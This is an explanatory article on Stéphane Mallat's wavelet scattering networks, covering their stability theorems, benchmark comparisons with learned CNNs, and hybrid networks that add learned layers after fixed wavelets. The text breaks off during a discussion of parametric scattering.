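# Scattering networks versus learned deep networks: Stéphane Mallat's fixed wavelets, the critique and the hybrid responses

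## What a scattering network computes without learning

A scattering network is a convolutional network (CNN) whose filters come from a mathematical formula rather than training data. A CNN slides small filters over an image, layer after layer, and applies a non-linear function after each layer. Training normally fits the filters of every layer to labelled images, which is called end-to-end learning. A scattering network instead uses wavelets, which are short oscillating filters with zero average, stretched and rotated so that each picks out detail at one scale and orientation. Training fits only the classifier that sorts the network's outputs into categories.

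Stéphane Mallat introduced the construction in *Group Invariant Scattering* (2011). At the time, he was known for his work on wavelets. His multiresolution theory and fast wavelet transform led to the JPEG-2000 image compression standard, according to the Collège de France's profile *Stéphane Mallat*. He has held the college's Data Science chair since 2017 and won the 2025 Gold Medal of the CNRS, the French national research centre, as the college reported in *Mathematician Stéphane Mallat awarded the 2025 CNRS Gold Medal* (2025).

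CNNs worked well, but the basic design questions (why several layers, how many, which filters, which non-linearity) had mostly experimental answers, as Bruna and Mallat (2012) pointed out in *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks*. They wrote down the properties that a good description of an image should have, then worked out which network has them.

Two handwritten threes differ in position and in how the writer bent the strokes. A useful description should barely change under a small shift or deformation, but it should not ignore deformation altogether, because enough bending turns a one into a seven. Discarding the phases of an image's Fourier transform gives a description that is exactly unchanged by a shift but can change greatly under a small deformation. Mallat shows that if an image contains a wave of frequency ξ and is enlarged by a small fraction s, this description changes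 by an amount proportional to s times ξ. For fine detail ξ is large, so even a tiny enlargement changes the description a lot. Wavelets avoid this because high-frequency wavelets respond to a wide band of frequencies, and a slightly displaced frequency mostly stays inside the same band.

### The transform, step by step

Call the image x. The simplest way to ignore small shifts is to blur, which means averaging the image with a smooth window φ about 2^J pixels wide. The number J is the scale of the network. This gives the output of order 0:

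S₀ = x ∗ φ

where ∗ stands for convolution, the sliding of a filter over the image. Blurring loses all detail finer than the window, and the remaining steps recover some of it.

The next step filters the image x with a bank of wavelets ψ, at J scales and L orientations. Bruna and Mallat use the Morlet wavelet, which is a complex wave multiplied by a Gaussian, with a small constant subtracted from the wave so that the wavelet sums to zero. Each response x ∗ ψ has a complex value at every position, with a modulus (its size) and a phase (its angle).

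The average of the wavelet responses x ∗ ψ over the whole image is always zero because ψ sums to zero, so it carries no information about the image. Mallat notes that any other linear transformation of the responses that is unaffected by shifts must also be zero. The network therefore needs a non-linear function between the filter and the average.

A plain wave shows why the modulus is a suitable non-linear function. Let x(u) = cos(ξu), and take a wavelet that passes only positive frequencies, with gain g at ξ. The response is ½·g·e^(iξu). Shifting the wave by c pixels multiplies this response by e^(−iξc), which has modulus 1, so only the phase changes. If the wave repeats every 8 pixels, for example, a shift of 2 pixels turns the phase by a quarter circle and leaves the modulus at ½·|g|. Taking the modulus therefore removes the effect of the shift completely in this case, and the result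 has a non-zero average. For a real image the same holds approximately, because the phase changes quickly from pixel to pixel while the modulus varies more slowly. The modulus is also the only option, up to a constant phase factor, if the non-linear function has to commute with deformations, preserve the size of the signal and never amplify differences.

Averaging the modulus gives the output of order 1:

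S₁ = |x ∗ ψ| ∗ φ

These numbers measure how much detail there is near each point at each scale and orientation. They closely resemble SIFT, a hand-designed image descriptor that adds up the strength of edges in eight directions.

But the average has again thrown something away, namely how the modulus varies inside the window. Suppose that two waves of nearly equal frequency both fall within the band of one wavelet. The modulus of the response then rises and falls at the difference of the two frequencies, as two slightly mistuned strings beat against each other. The window φ flattens the beat. A second wavelet ψ′, tuned to the beat frequency, picks it up, and a second modulus and average give the output of order 2:

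S₂ = ||x ∗ ψ| ∗ ψ′| ∗ φ

Bruna and Mallat show two images, one made of sharp edges and the other a uniform texture, that have identical first-order outputs but different second-order outputs.

The network can compute further orders, but they contain little energy (the sum of squared values). On Caltech-101 photographs with J = 3, order 0 holds about 76% of the energy, order 1 about 22%, order 2 about 1.5% and order 3 0.02%. Larger windows move energy to higher orders, and at J = 7 order 2 holds 22% and order 3 holds 3.6%. Most implementations stop at order 2.

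### Counting the channels

Each combination of wavelets produces one channel, a feature image of its own. Order 0 gives one channel and order 1 gives JL. At order 2 the count is smaller than it might be, because the modulus moves energy towards lower frequencies and only a second wavelet coarser than the first finds anything. There are J(J−1)/2 such pairs of scales, each with L² pairs of orientations. One colour band therefore has

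1 + JL + J(J−1)L²/2

channels. With J = 3 and L = 8 that makes 1 + 24 + 192 = 217, and three colour bands give 651.

After the blur, neighbouring pixels have nearly the same value, so the network needs to keep only one in every 2^J along each side. For J = 3, a colour image of 224×224 pixels becomes an array of 28×28×651. The array holds about 510,000 numbers, compared with 150,000 in the original, even though its spatial grid is smaller.

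### What the theorems guarantee

Mallat proves that the distance between the transform's outputs for two images is at most the distance between the images, so adding noise to an image changes the output by no more than the size of the noise.

Moving the image by c pixels changes the output by at most an amount proportional to |c|/2^J, where 2^J is the width of the window in pixels. This bound tends to zero as the window grows. A shift much smaller than the window therefore hardly changes the output, but a shift as large as the window may change it a good deal, and at J = 3 the window is only 8 pixels wide.

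The result on deformations is the one that sets the construction apart. Describe a deformation by a displacement τ(u), which says how far the point u moves. For a network with m orders (three of them here, counting order 0), the output changes by at most

C · m · ‖x‖ · ( max|τ| / 2^J + max|∇τ| + max|Hτ| )

where C is a constant, ‖x‖ is the size of the image, ∇τ measures local stretching and Hτ measures how abruptly the stretching varies. (The middle term also carries a logarithmic factor, and the stretching must not exceed one half.) The bound has no frequency in it. Enlarging an image by 1% changes the output by an amount of the order of 1% of its size, however fine the detail, provided that the window is wide enough for the first term to drop out. That proviso has some bite. For an enlargement about the centre of a 224-pixel image, the window would have to be more than 100 pixels wide.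 With J = 3 the guarantee covers stretching within small neighbourhoods, and whatever comes after the scattering stage must deal with the larger displacements.

A network that always output zero would have all the properties described so far. Mallat rules this out by proving that all the orders together carry exactly the energy of the image, if the wavelet meets an extra condition. *Energy Propagation in Scattering Convolution Networks Can Be Arbitrarily Slow* (2024) describes that condition as rather restrictive and technical. In *Energy Propagation in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wiatowski, Grohs and Bölcskei (2017) proved energy conservation under milder conditions, which several other families of filters also meet. Without restrictions on the signal, however, the remaining energy can decay arbitrarily slowly from layer to layer, according to the 2024 paper. Stopping at order 2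 is therefore justified by measurements of natural images, not by a general theorem.

Preserving total energy also does not guarantee that different images produce clearly different outputs. Each increase of J either reduces the distance between their outputs or leaves it unchanged. A wider window makes the network more tolerant of shifts but less able to discriminate between images, so the right J depends on the task.

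### Digits and textures

The practical case rested on two kinds of image. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Bruna and Mallat computed scattering outputs of order up to 2 and gave them to one of two standard classifiers. The first, based on principal component analysis (PCA), describes each digit by an average and its main directions of variation. The second is a support vector machine (SVM), which fits boundaries between the classes. These are the percentages of errors, beside those of a trained CNN:

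| Training images | Scattering + PCA | Scattering + SVM | Trained CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 4.7 | 5.6 | 7.18 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 3.21 |
| 5,000 | 1.03 | 1.4 | 1.52 |
| 10,000 | 0.88 | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| 20,000 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 0.7 | 0.43 | 0.53 |

The scattering network's headline error rate was 0.43%, against 0.53% for the CNN, but that is a difference of ten digits in 10,000 test images, and the comparison left out networks trained on artificially deformed copies of the digits. The top rows of the table are better evidence. With 300 training examples, the scattering network made about a third fewer errors than the CNN, as one would expect if information that a CNN has to learn from data is already built into its fixed filters. On randomly rotated digits, with 12,000 training images, the scattering network's error rate was 4.4% and the CNN's was 8.8%.

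Adding second-order coefficients reduced errors on the digits by about 30%, more than their small share of the energy suggests. Cross-validation chose a window of 8 pixels for the digits, and at that scale these coefficients hold 1.5% of the energy in photographs.

The texture test used CUReT, a collection of 61 materials photographed in varying light and pose, with 46 training images of each. The best window was the whole image, since the position of a particular thread doesn't help identify a cloth. The error rate was 0.2% for scattering up to order 2, 0.5% for order 1 alone, and 1% for a Fourier spectrum. The best earlier method that Bruna and Mallat cite had an error rate of 1.53%.

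Digit and texture classification suit the method unusually well, because digits of one class differ mostly by shifts and deformations, and a texture is statistically the same everywhere. Bruna and Mallat acknowledged that images of everyday objects vary in more complex ways that must be learned from the data, and suggested using wavelets for the first two layers and learned filters after them.

### Are the wavelets essential?

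Wiatowski and Bölcskei (2015), in *A Mathematical Theory of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Feature Extraction*, prove related guarantees for a far larger family of networks. The filters may be wavelets, random filters or learned ones. The non-linear function may be the modulus, the rectified linear unit (which sets negative values to zero) or any other that amplifies differences by no more than a fixed factor. Layers may differ, and each may include pooling, the merging of neighbouring values. The guarantees require only that no layer amplifies its input overall, and rescaling the filters is enough to ensure this.

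In their theorem, tolerance of shifts comes from depth. A shift of t pixels changes the output of layer n by at most an amount proportional to t divided by the product of the pooling factors up to that layer. Three layers that each halve the resolution give a divisor of 8, which matches a scattering window with J = 3. This shift tolerance therefore does not require wavelets. The theorem still does not cover the CNNs in ordinary use, because its family of networks excludes max-pooling (keeping only the largest of several neighbouring values) and applies each filter to a single channel, whereas an ordinary CNN sums over many.

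Wiatowski and Bölcskei's deformation result is weaker than it first appears. For images with no frequencies above R, deformation changes the output by at most an amount proportional to R · max|τ|. The proof relies on the network not amplifying differences and on a deformed image of limited bandwidth being close to the original. Only the first is a property of the network. Wiatowski and Bölcskei say that the bound holds for every mapping that does not amplify differences. The identity, which returns the pixels unchanged, is one such mapping. On CUReT, the PCA classifier had an error rate of 17% on raw pixels and 0.2% on scattering outputs, so a guarantee that covers both can hardly explain the difference. They also concede that sharp edges have no frequency limit, and that for large R the bound is "effectively rendered void". A companion result covers cartoon-like images with edges, using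 the same two-part argument.

Nicola and Trapasso (2022), in *Stability of the scattering transform for deformations with minimal regularity*, distinguish between stability "inherited" from the class of signals and "structural" stability, which comes from the network's design. Mallat's bound is structural. For example, a uniform shift may displace a signal far without stretching it. For such a shift, Mallat's bound shrinks as the window grows, while the bound of Wiatowski and Bölcskei does not change.

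For a network of unlimited depth, Mallat's theorem applies only to signals for which a certain infinite sum is finite. Wiatowski and Bölcskei object that this condition seems difficult to verify. That is a fair objection to the full theorem, but it matters less in practice because the version given above, for a fixed number of orders, does not involve the sum. Nicola and Trapasso also largely answer the objection for one-dimensional signals by showing that a mild smoothness condition is enough, given suitable wavelets.

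They also showed that the deformation needs only slightly more than one derivative for stability, where Mallat had assumed two. Below one derivative, stability fails. Their counterexample applies ever finer wrinkles to ever finer signals. The displacement shrinks to zero but the stretching does not, and the output keeps changing by at least a fixed amount whatever the window. The case of exactly one derivative remained open.

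*Generalized moduli of continuity under irregular or random deformations via multiscale analysis* (2021) points out that the choice of wavelets is crucial to Mallat's proof for smooth deformations, while small irregular deformations follow a more general rule. But *Group-invariant max filtering* (2022) reaches the same kind of bound with a different construction, which compares the image with a fixed template at every position and keeps only the best match. For suitable templates, its stability matches Mallat's, and the bound has no Hτ term. Wavelets are therefore one way to get structural stability, and the theorems give no reason to think they are the only way.

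## Roto-translation scattering and the accuracy gap

Bruna and Mallat's network classified digits and textures well but was not powerful enough for photographs of objects. In *Deep Roto-Translation Scattering for Object Classification* (2015), Oyallon and Mallat built a stronger network, still with fixed wavelets, that handles rotation as well as shifts and small deformations.

### A wavelet transform over position and angle

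The earlier network filters each first-order channel separately, so its second layer never compares responses at different orientations. Such comparisons can help identify corners, where wavelets of two orientations respond strongly near the same point, and curves, along which the orientation with the strongest response changes gradually.

The new second layer makes use of what happens to the wavelet responses when the image turns. Suppose the network uses eight orientations, 22.5° apart. Near a straight edge, one of the eight moduli is large. If the image turns by 22.5°, the edge moves to another place, and the large value there appears in the next orientation channel. For a rotation by any angle α,

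|x_α ∗ ψ_{j,θ}|(p) = |x ∗ ψ_{j,θ−α}|(r_α p)

where x_α is the rotated image, p a position, j the scale of the wavelet, θ its angle, and r_α the rotation of the position. Turning the image therefore rotates the positions and shifts the angle index θ by α.

Wavelets already deal well with shifts, so Oyallon and Mallat treat θ as a third coordinate beside the two coordinates of position. They filter the first-order moduli with a product of two wavelets:

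ψ_{j′,β}(p) · ψ̄_k(θ)

The first factor is an ordinary image wavelet with a larger scale j′ and an orientation β. The second is a one-dimensional wavelet that runs along the angles. A modulus and a spatial average follow, as before. One colour band now has 1 + JL + J(J−1)L² channels, or 409 for J = 3 and L = 8, compared with 217 in the earlier network.

### Why the network keeps the angle

Sifre and Mallat (2013), in *Rotation, Scaling and Deformation Invariant Scattering for Texture Discrimination*, had already used wavelets over position and angle to classify textures. They averaged the result over space and all angles, so rotating a texture hardly changes the output.

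They also showed why the network has to treat position and angle together. In a texture made of vertical and horizontal strokes, the horizontal strokes can cross the vertical ones or lie between them. A joint transform distinguishes these two arrangements, but a network that first removes the position of each orientation separately and then removes the angle gives the same output for both.

On UIUC, a collection of 25 materials photographed from uncontrolled viewpoints, treating rotation jointly with translation raised accuracy from 50.0% to 77.1% with five training images per material. On KTH-TIPS, which contains no rotations, accuracy rose only from 69.1% to 69.5%, so the gain on UIUC seems to come from handling rotation. Adding logarithms, averaging over scales and training on rescaled versions of the outputs raised UIUC accuracy to 93.3%.

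Objects are different, because people mostly photograph them upright and orientation then helps to identify them. Oyallon and Mallat considered full rotation invariance too strong a prior for objects (a prior is knowledge built into a model before it has any data). They averaged over position only. For a small rotation, the output Φ then changes roughly along a straight line:

Φ(x_α) ≈ Φ(x) + α·v

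where v is the direction of the change. A linear classifier computes a score w · Φ(x) for each class, so the rotation changes the score by α(w · v). If rotation is irrelevant to a class, training can choose weights w for which w · v is close to zero. If orientation matters, training can choose weights that use it.

### Feature selection and classifier

With J = 6 and eight orientations, a 256×256-pixel Caltech photograph yields about 94,500 coefficients, nearly all of them second-order. Oyallon and Mallat first take the logarithms of these coefficients. A change in lighting multiplies the coefficients by a factor, which the logarithm turns into an added constant that a linear operation can remove.

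The next step selects features for each class. It first picks the coefficient that correlates best with a target that is 1 for training images of the class and 0 for all others. It then subtracts from the remaining coefficients whatever the chosen one predicts, and repeats the selection. On CIFAR-10 this reduces about 20,000 coefficients to 1,500. The last step is an SVM with a Gaussian kernel, which compares images by the distance between their feature vectors.

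The selection step raised the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier on CIFAR-10 from 55% to 70%, though it helped the SVM less. The wavelets are fixed, but labelled data influence which of their outputs reach the classifier.

### Results on Caltech and CIFAR

Caltech-101 and Caltech-256 contain photographs in 101 and 256 categories, and the tests used 30 training images per category. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images in each of 10 categories, and CIFAR-100 has 500 in each of 100. The images in both are only 32×32 pixels. The table compares the accuracy (in per cent) of scattering, the best unsupervised method that Oyallon and Mallat cite, and a supervised CNN. An unsupervised method here is one that fits its features to images without labels.

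| Dataset | Scattering | Best unsupervised method | Supervised CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 | 79.9 | 82.5 | 91.4 |
| Caltech-256 | 43.6 | 50.7 | 70.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 82.3 | 83.1 | 91.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.8 | 60.8 | 65.4 |

The scattering figures are from the revised paper. The first version, from 2014, had 79.5, 42.8, 82.2 and 56.3, which doesn't change the comparison.

Scattering was much more accurate than other fixed representations. On Caltech-101, SIFT features reached 42.4% accuracy and a network with random filters reached 62.9%. Oyallon and Mallat attribute the gain over SIFT to the second-order coefficients, since the first-order ones resemble SIFT. Their feature selection and Gaussian kernel probably contributed too, because the SIFT result came from a linear SVM.

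Scattering also held up well against unsupervised learning. The best unsupervised method differed between Caltech and CIFAR, while the scattering network changed only in image size. One unsupervised method, RFL, had results on both collections. It scored slightly higher than scattering on CIFAR-10 (83.1%) but lower on Caltech-101 (75.3%) and CIFAR-100 (54.2%). Oyallon and Mallat concluded that unsupervised learning had not captured any geometry more powerful than rigid movements and small deformations. Supervised CNNs were 9 to 27 points ahead of scattering, so they had evidently captured something more.

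### ImageNet

ImageNet is a much larger test, with 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. Zarka, Thiry and colleagues (2019) tested scattering on its own there in *Deep Network Classification by Scattering and Homotopy Dictionary Learning*. They used a window of 16 pixels (J = 4) and no wavelets along the angle, which gives a 14×14 array of 1,539 channels. They then trained either a linear classifier or a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a stack of fully connected learned layers, on this array. The MLP had the same design as the last layers of AlexNet, the CNN that won the 2012 ImageNet competition. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the model's first guess is correct, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which the correct label is among its first five guesses.

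| Representation | Classifier | Top-1 (%) | Top-5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattering | Linear | 26.1 | 44.7 |
| Scattering | MLP | 42.0 | 65.3 |
| Fisher vectors | MLP | 55.6 | 78.4 |
| AlexNet | MLP | 56.5 | 79.1 |

Fisher vectors summarise how local descriptors such as SIFT are distributed over an image.

AlexNet is itself far behind current networks. *MAPS* (2026) lists top-1 accuracies of 76.1% for ResNet-50, a 50-layer CNN designed in 2015, and 84.1% for ConvNeXt-Base, a modern CNN. *ViT-5* (2026) reports 86.0% for a large vision transformer (described below) trained only on ImageNet images. A linear classifier on features learned from billions of images and videos reaches 89.3% in *Xray-Visual Models* (2026), compared with 26.1% for a linear classifier on scattering outputs.

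### The argument against fixed filters

The figures suggest an argument with four premises:

1. Fixed scattering is less accurate than learned networks.
2. The gap grows with the complexity of the images.
3. The fixed filters cause the gap.
4. Hand-designed priors therefore set a ceiling on accuracy.

On ImageNet, scattering alone is clearly less accurate. The Caltech results are less straightforward, because the CNNs there learned their filters from ImageNet and only the final classifier from Caltech. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013), the source of the 70.6% for Caltech-256, also reports the network's accuracy when trained on the Caltech images alone. Scattering was much more accurate under that condition. On Caltech-101, it reached 79.9%, compared with 46.5% for the network. On Caltech-256, it reached 43.6% with 30 training images per category,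 while the network reached 31.2% with 45.

This objection is limited, though, because a CNN can reuse what it learned from a million other photographs, while a scattering network has no filters that extra photographs could improve. Oyallon and Mallat themselves took the success of the transfer as a sign that supervised CNNs learn generic properties of images.

Both methods used the same CIFAR training images. Oyallon and Mallat wanted to leave out data augmentation (training on shifted or mirrored copies), but the CNN's 91.8% on CIFAR-10 probably includes it. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) lists the same CNN at 90.3% without augmentation and 92.0% with it. Using the 90.3% figure would reduce the CIFAR-10 gap from 9.5 points to about 8. However, a comparison without augmentation understates what CNNs can achieve, since the best ones in that list exceed 95% with heavy augmentation.

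The choice of classifier matters more. Replacing the linear classifier with an MLP raised the ImageNet accuracy of scattering by 16 points, with no change to the wavelets. AlexNet also ends in an MLP, so comparing its 56.5% with the 26.1% that scattering reached with a linear classifier is misleading. With similar classifiers, the gap is 14.5 points.

The claim that the gap grows with complexity is only partly right. Scattering was slightly more accurate than a CNN on handwritten digits and is less accurate on photographs, but the gap among photograph datasets doesn't grow consistently with complexity. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many categories as CIFAR-10 but a slightly smaller gap, which Oyallon and Mallat attribute to having fewer training images per category. The largest gap, on Caltech-256, is due in large part to training on ImageNet. Because the amount of training data varies along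 with image complexity, these comparisons cannot separate their effects.

### Are the fixed filters the cause?

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Patches in Deep Convolutional Kernels Methods* (2021), Thiry, Belilovsky and colleagues, including Oyallon, tested filters derived from data without labels. They cut small patches at random from the training images and whitened them, which removes the correlations between neighbouring pixels and gives every direction of variation a similar weight. At each position in a new image, they recorded which 40% of the stored patches were closest to the image there. They averaged these yes-or-no records over regions and trained a linear classifier on the averages.

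With 2,048 patches, this method reached 35.9% top-1 and 57.4% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, about 10 and 13 points higher than scattering with a linear classifier, even though it used 128×128 images and scattering used 224×224. On CIFAR-10, it reached 86.7% with 60,000 patches. Replacing the patches with random noise lowered accuracy by 8.1 points, so the statistics of real images matter.

Training the patches with labels did not improve accuracy. When Thiry and colleagues trained 2,048 patches end to end with the classifier on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 0.1 points. The patches are also fairly generic, since using ImageNet patches to classify CIFAR-10 images lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points. Filters can therefore outperform Mallat's wavelets under a linear classifier without supervised learning. This advantage may disappear with a stronger classifier. With one hidden layer on top, the patches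 reached 39.4% on ImageNet at 64×64 pixels, while scattering with a larger MLP reached 42.0% at full resolution.

Learned filters also add little accuracy in a shallow network. Thiry and colleagues cite CNNs trained end to end on ImageNet that reached 26% top-5 accuracy with one hidden layer and 44% with two. A linear classifier on fixed scattering outputs reached 44.7%.

Zeiler and Fergus's measurements support the same conclusion. They trained a linear SVM on the output of successive layers of their ImageNet-trained CNN. On Caltech-101, accuracy rose from 44.8% after the first layer to 66.2% after the second, 72.3% after the third, 76.6% after the fourth and 86.2% after the fifth. Scattering, at 79.9%, falls between the fourth and fifth layers. The comparison is inexact because scattering used a Gaussian SVM and feature selection, but on this dataset the fixed wavelets seem to work about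 as well as several learned layers.

Fisher vectors start from hand-designed descriptors, yet with a learned MLP on top they come within a point of AlexNet. This is further evidence that the gap between scattering and AlexNet has more to do with how a network encodes and combines local responses than with whether it learned its first filters.

### Is there a ceiling?

Vision transformers seem to offer the best support for the idea of a ceiling, because they have less built-in geometry than CNNs. A vision transformer divides the image into patches, and learned weights determine how much each patch draws on every other. It has no small filters that slide across the image, so it must learn from data much of what a CNN has by design. On ImageNet, a base-sized vision transformer reached 84.2% accuracy in tests by Wang and colleagues, compared with 83.8% for a ConvNeXt that was about the same size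 and needed about as much computation.

A lead of 0.4 points shows that a strong geometric prior is unnecessary at this scale, but it hardly shows that such a prior does harm. Wang and colleagues also note that hybrids of transformers and CNNs, which build in more geometry, often do better on datasets of moderate size. Vision transformers also build in some geometry. Wang and colleagues' network encodes the relative and absolute position of each patch. With only the relative encoding, it would treat an image and a copy with its patches in mirrored order as the same. They kept the absolute positions to avoid this invariance, much as Oyallon and Mallat kept the angle.

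The case for learning gets stronger with more data. In *Xray-Visual Models*, accuracy on ImageNet rises steadily as the number of distinct training examples grows from one billion to five billion. A scattering network can use more data only to improve its classifier, so its accuracy must level off once the classifier makes the best possible use of the fixed outputs.

Nobody has established where that level is, and it depends on the design. Scattering was nearly twice as accurate as SIFT on Caltech-101, and whitened patches later added ten points on ImageNet without any supervised filters. Oyallon and Mallat point out that wavelets can be built for many other groups of transformations, including changes of scale and colour. The difficulty is finding out which transformations matter for recognising objects, and supervised networks seem able to learn them from examples.

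The ceiling also applies only to networks whose whole representation is fixed. If learned layers follow the wavelets, the limit depends on whether the wavelets and averaging have discarded information those layers need.

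## Hybrid networks that learn only the later layers

A hybrid network has a fixed scattering stage followed by learned layers. In *Scaling the Scattering Transform*, Oyallon, Belilovsky and Zagoruyko (2017) compared such networks with fully learned ones on ImageNet and concluded that a CNN does not necessarily need to learn its early layers. They used wavelets for the geometry and training for everything else, much as Bruna and Mallat had suggested.

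The comparison depended on faster software, because training on ImageNet crops and mirrors the images anew at every pass, so their scattering outputs must be recomputed each time. An older program took 160 seconds to compute these outputs for 128 colour images of 256×256 pixels at J = 2. *Scattering Networks for Hybrid Representation Learning* (2018), the journal version of the work by Oyallon, Zagoruyko and colleagues, describes a program for graphics processors that takes 0.71 seconds.

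### The Shared Local Encoder

The simpler of their two designs delays mixing distant parts of the image for as long as possible. Its scattering stage has J = 4, so a 224×224 image becomes a 14×14 grid with 1,251 channels, and the numbers at each grid position describe a patch about 16 pixels wide. Three 1×1 convolutions follow, each computing new channels at every position using only the old channels at that position. Oyallon and colleagues call these three layers the Shared Local Encoder, because all 196 positions share weights. Fully connected layers then combine the positions and classify the image.

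| Network | Top-1 (%) | Top-5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors + fully connected layers | 55.6 | 78.4 |
| AlexNet | 56.9 | 80.1 |
| Scattering + Shared Local Encoder | 57.0 | 79.6 |

AlexNet combines neighbouring positions from the start, and by its second layer each value depends on a patch 32 pixels wide. Oyallon and colleagues were surprised that a network could match AlexNet while processing small patches separately until its last few layers.

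Much of the accuracy comes from the 1×1 convolutions. Zarka and colleagues reached only 42.0% with an MLP directly on scattering outputs, though their training set-up differed. A cleaner comparison uses Caltech-101, with the same kind of linear SVM at every stage. The SVM reached 62.8% accuracy on the raw scattering outputs, and 76.5%, 80.1% and 82.9% on the outputs of the first, second and third 1×1 layers, which Oyallon and colleagues trained on ImageNet.

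### What the first learned layer computes

The channels inside an ordinary CNN have no known meaning, which makes its layers hard to interpret. Here every input channel has a known scale and orientation. For one output of the first 1×1 layer, and for a given scale and colour, the weights on the first-order channels form a list w(0), …, w(7), one for each of the eight orientations. A Fourier transform along this list,

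ŵ(ω) = Σ w(l) · e^(−2πiωl/8)

measures how quickly the weights vary with orientation.

Rotating the image by one orientation step moves each response to the next orientation channel. If all eight weights are equal, only ŵ(0) is nonzero and the weighted sum stays the same. If the weights alternate between +1 and −1, the highest angular frequency, the sum changes sign. Weights at low angular frequencies therefore make the output less sensitive to small rotations.

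Oyallon and colleagues summed |ŵ(ω)|² over all outputs, scales and colours, and found most of the energy at low frequencies. They found the same for the second-order weights, which depend on two angles, and concluded that training builds invariance to local rotations. "Reduced sensitivity" would be more exact, since only the zero frequency is fully invariant. The classifier on Oyallon and Mallat's fixed network can learn the same kind of tolerance.

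They then set the smallest 80% of the Fourier coefficients to zero without retraining the network. Top-1 and top-5 accuracy each fell by about 2 points. They took this as evidence that angular frequencies are a natural way to describe the layer. The result would be more informative if they had also reported the effect of making the same cut directly to the weights.

### Scattering followed by a ResNet

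The other design puts a modern CNN after the wavelets. A ResNet consists of blocks that each add a correction to their input, which makes very deep networks easier to train. ResNet-18 has an initial layer, four stages of two blocks each and a final classifier. Oyallon and colleagues replaced the initial layer and the first two stages with a scattering stage at J = 3, followed by one learned layer that reduces the scattering output from 651 channels to 256. The resulting hybrid has ten learned layers. They trained it and ResNet-18 with the same settings.

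| Network | Top-1 (%) | Top-5 (%) | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattering + ResNet-10 | 68.7 | 88.6 | 12.8 |
| ResNet-18 | 68.9 | 88.8 | 11.7 |
| ResNet-200 | 78.3 | 94.2 | 64.7 |

The hybrid is nearly as accurate as ResNet-18, while scattering alone is far less accurate. The fixed stage must therefore preserve much information that a simple classifier cannot use, so the wavelets do not limit scattering's performance at this level of accuracy.

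Image reconstructions support this. Oyallon and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted it until its scattering outputs matched those of a photograph. The result resembled the photograph for J up to 4. At J = 5 and 6, some corners and borders were wrong, and from J = 7 little more than texture remained. They therefore kept J below 5 in their hybrids.

The hybrid omits the first half of ResNet-18's layers, which hold only about 6% of the parameters in a standard ResNet-18. It has fewer layers than ResNet-18 but slightly more parameters overall. ResNet-18 is also a modest target, almost ten points less accurate than ResNet-200, and a deeper network might use detail that a shallower one ignores.

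On CIFAR-10 the hybrid did fall behind two wide ResNets (ResNets with more channels per layer). Trained on all 50,000 training images, it reached 93.1% accuracy, compared with their 95.7% and 96.0%, so it made at least 60% more errors. Oyallon and colleagues point out that they used training settings that other researchers had tuned for networks working directly on pixels. Better settings might narrow the gap, but the team did not show this.

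### Deeper hybrids with first-order scattering

*Compressing the Input for CNNs with the First-Order Scattering Transform* (Oyallon, Belilovsky and colleagues, 2018) drops the second order because a second-order scattering stage was too slow to combine with a ResNet-50. At J = 3, this leaves 3 × (1 + 8×3) = 75 channels on a 28×28 grid. These 58,800 values are 39% as many as in the original image, whereas the second-order output is more than three times as large as the image. At J = 2, even the first-order output would be slightly larger than the image. At J = 4, it would be much smaller, but images reconstructed from it lose fine detail and its exact position.

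The table gives top-1 accuracy on ImageNet for these hybrids and for comparable networks that learn from pixels.

| Hybrid | Accuracy (%) | Fully learned network | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First order + ResNet-10 | 67.7 | ResNet-18 | 68.9 |
| First order + ResNet-50 | 74.5 | ResNet-50 | 76.1 |
| First order + wide ResNet-50 | 76.2 | Wide ResNet-50 | 77.9 |

The ten-layer hybrid did only one point worse without second-order scattering coefficients. These coefficients had mattered more to simple classifiers of handwritten digits, but learned layers can apparently recover most of what the coefficients contribute.

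The hybrids in this table trail by 1.2 to 1.7 points, and the gap hardly grows from ResNet-50 to its wide version. Fixed first layers therefore remain usable in stronger networks, with a small loss of accuracy. Second-order scattering nearly removed that loss for ResNet-18, but it is unknown whether it would do so in a deeper network because nobody in this line of work trained that version.

Because of the smaller grid, the learned part of the ResNet-50 hybrid processed 64 images in about a quarter less time than ResNet-50, and a single graphics card could train on 175 images at once instead of 120. The timing excludes the scattering stage, so it overstates the gain for anyone who starts from raw images.

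Oyallon and colleagues also tested the hybrid on object detection, where a network has to locate objects as well as name them. The usual measure is mean average precision, and higher is better. On the Pascal VOC photographs, the hybrid scored 73.3, compared with 70.5 for ResNet-50 and 72.5 for ResNet-101. On COCO, a larger collection, it scored 32.2, between ResNet-50 at 31.0 and ResNet-101 at 34.5. The hybrid's slightly lower ImageNet accuracy apparently did not make it a worse starting point for other tasks.

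### Do the wavelets matter?

The hybrid network's parity with ResNet-18 shows that a scattering stage can replace learned early layers. The later layers might do equally well with some other fixed description of small patches. The 2017 ImageNet experiments with ResNets did not test one, so they do not show that wavelets are especially good for this purpose.

In the journal version, Oyallon and colleagues trained a hybrid to 91.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, froze its learned layers and replaced the scattering stage with a five-layer CNN. Training only the new layers brought accuracy within one point of the original. They concluded that a CNN can learn the scattering representation. However, they trained the new layers to classify images, not to reproduce scattering outputs, so those layers may have learned a different representation that works about as well.

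*Parametric Scattering Networks* (2021) makes the missing comparison between fixed and trained wavelets, though only on smaller datasets. Four numbers define each Morlet wavelet: its window width, frequency, orientation and elongation. With J = 2 and eight orientations, there are 16 wavelets and so 64 numbers. The experiments either kept these numbers fixed or trained them together with a wide ResNet, starting from the standard arrangement or from random values.

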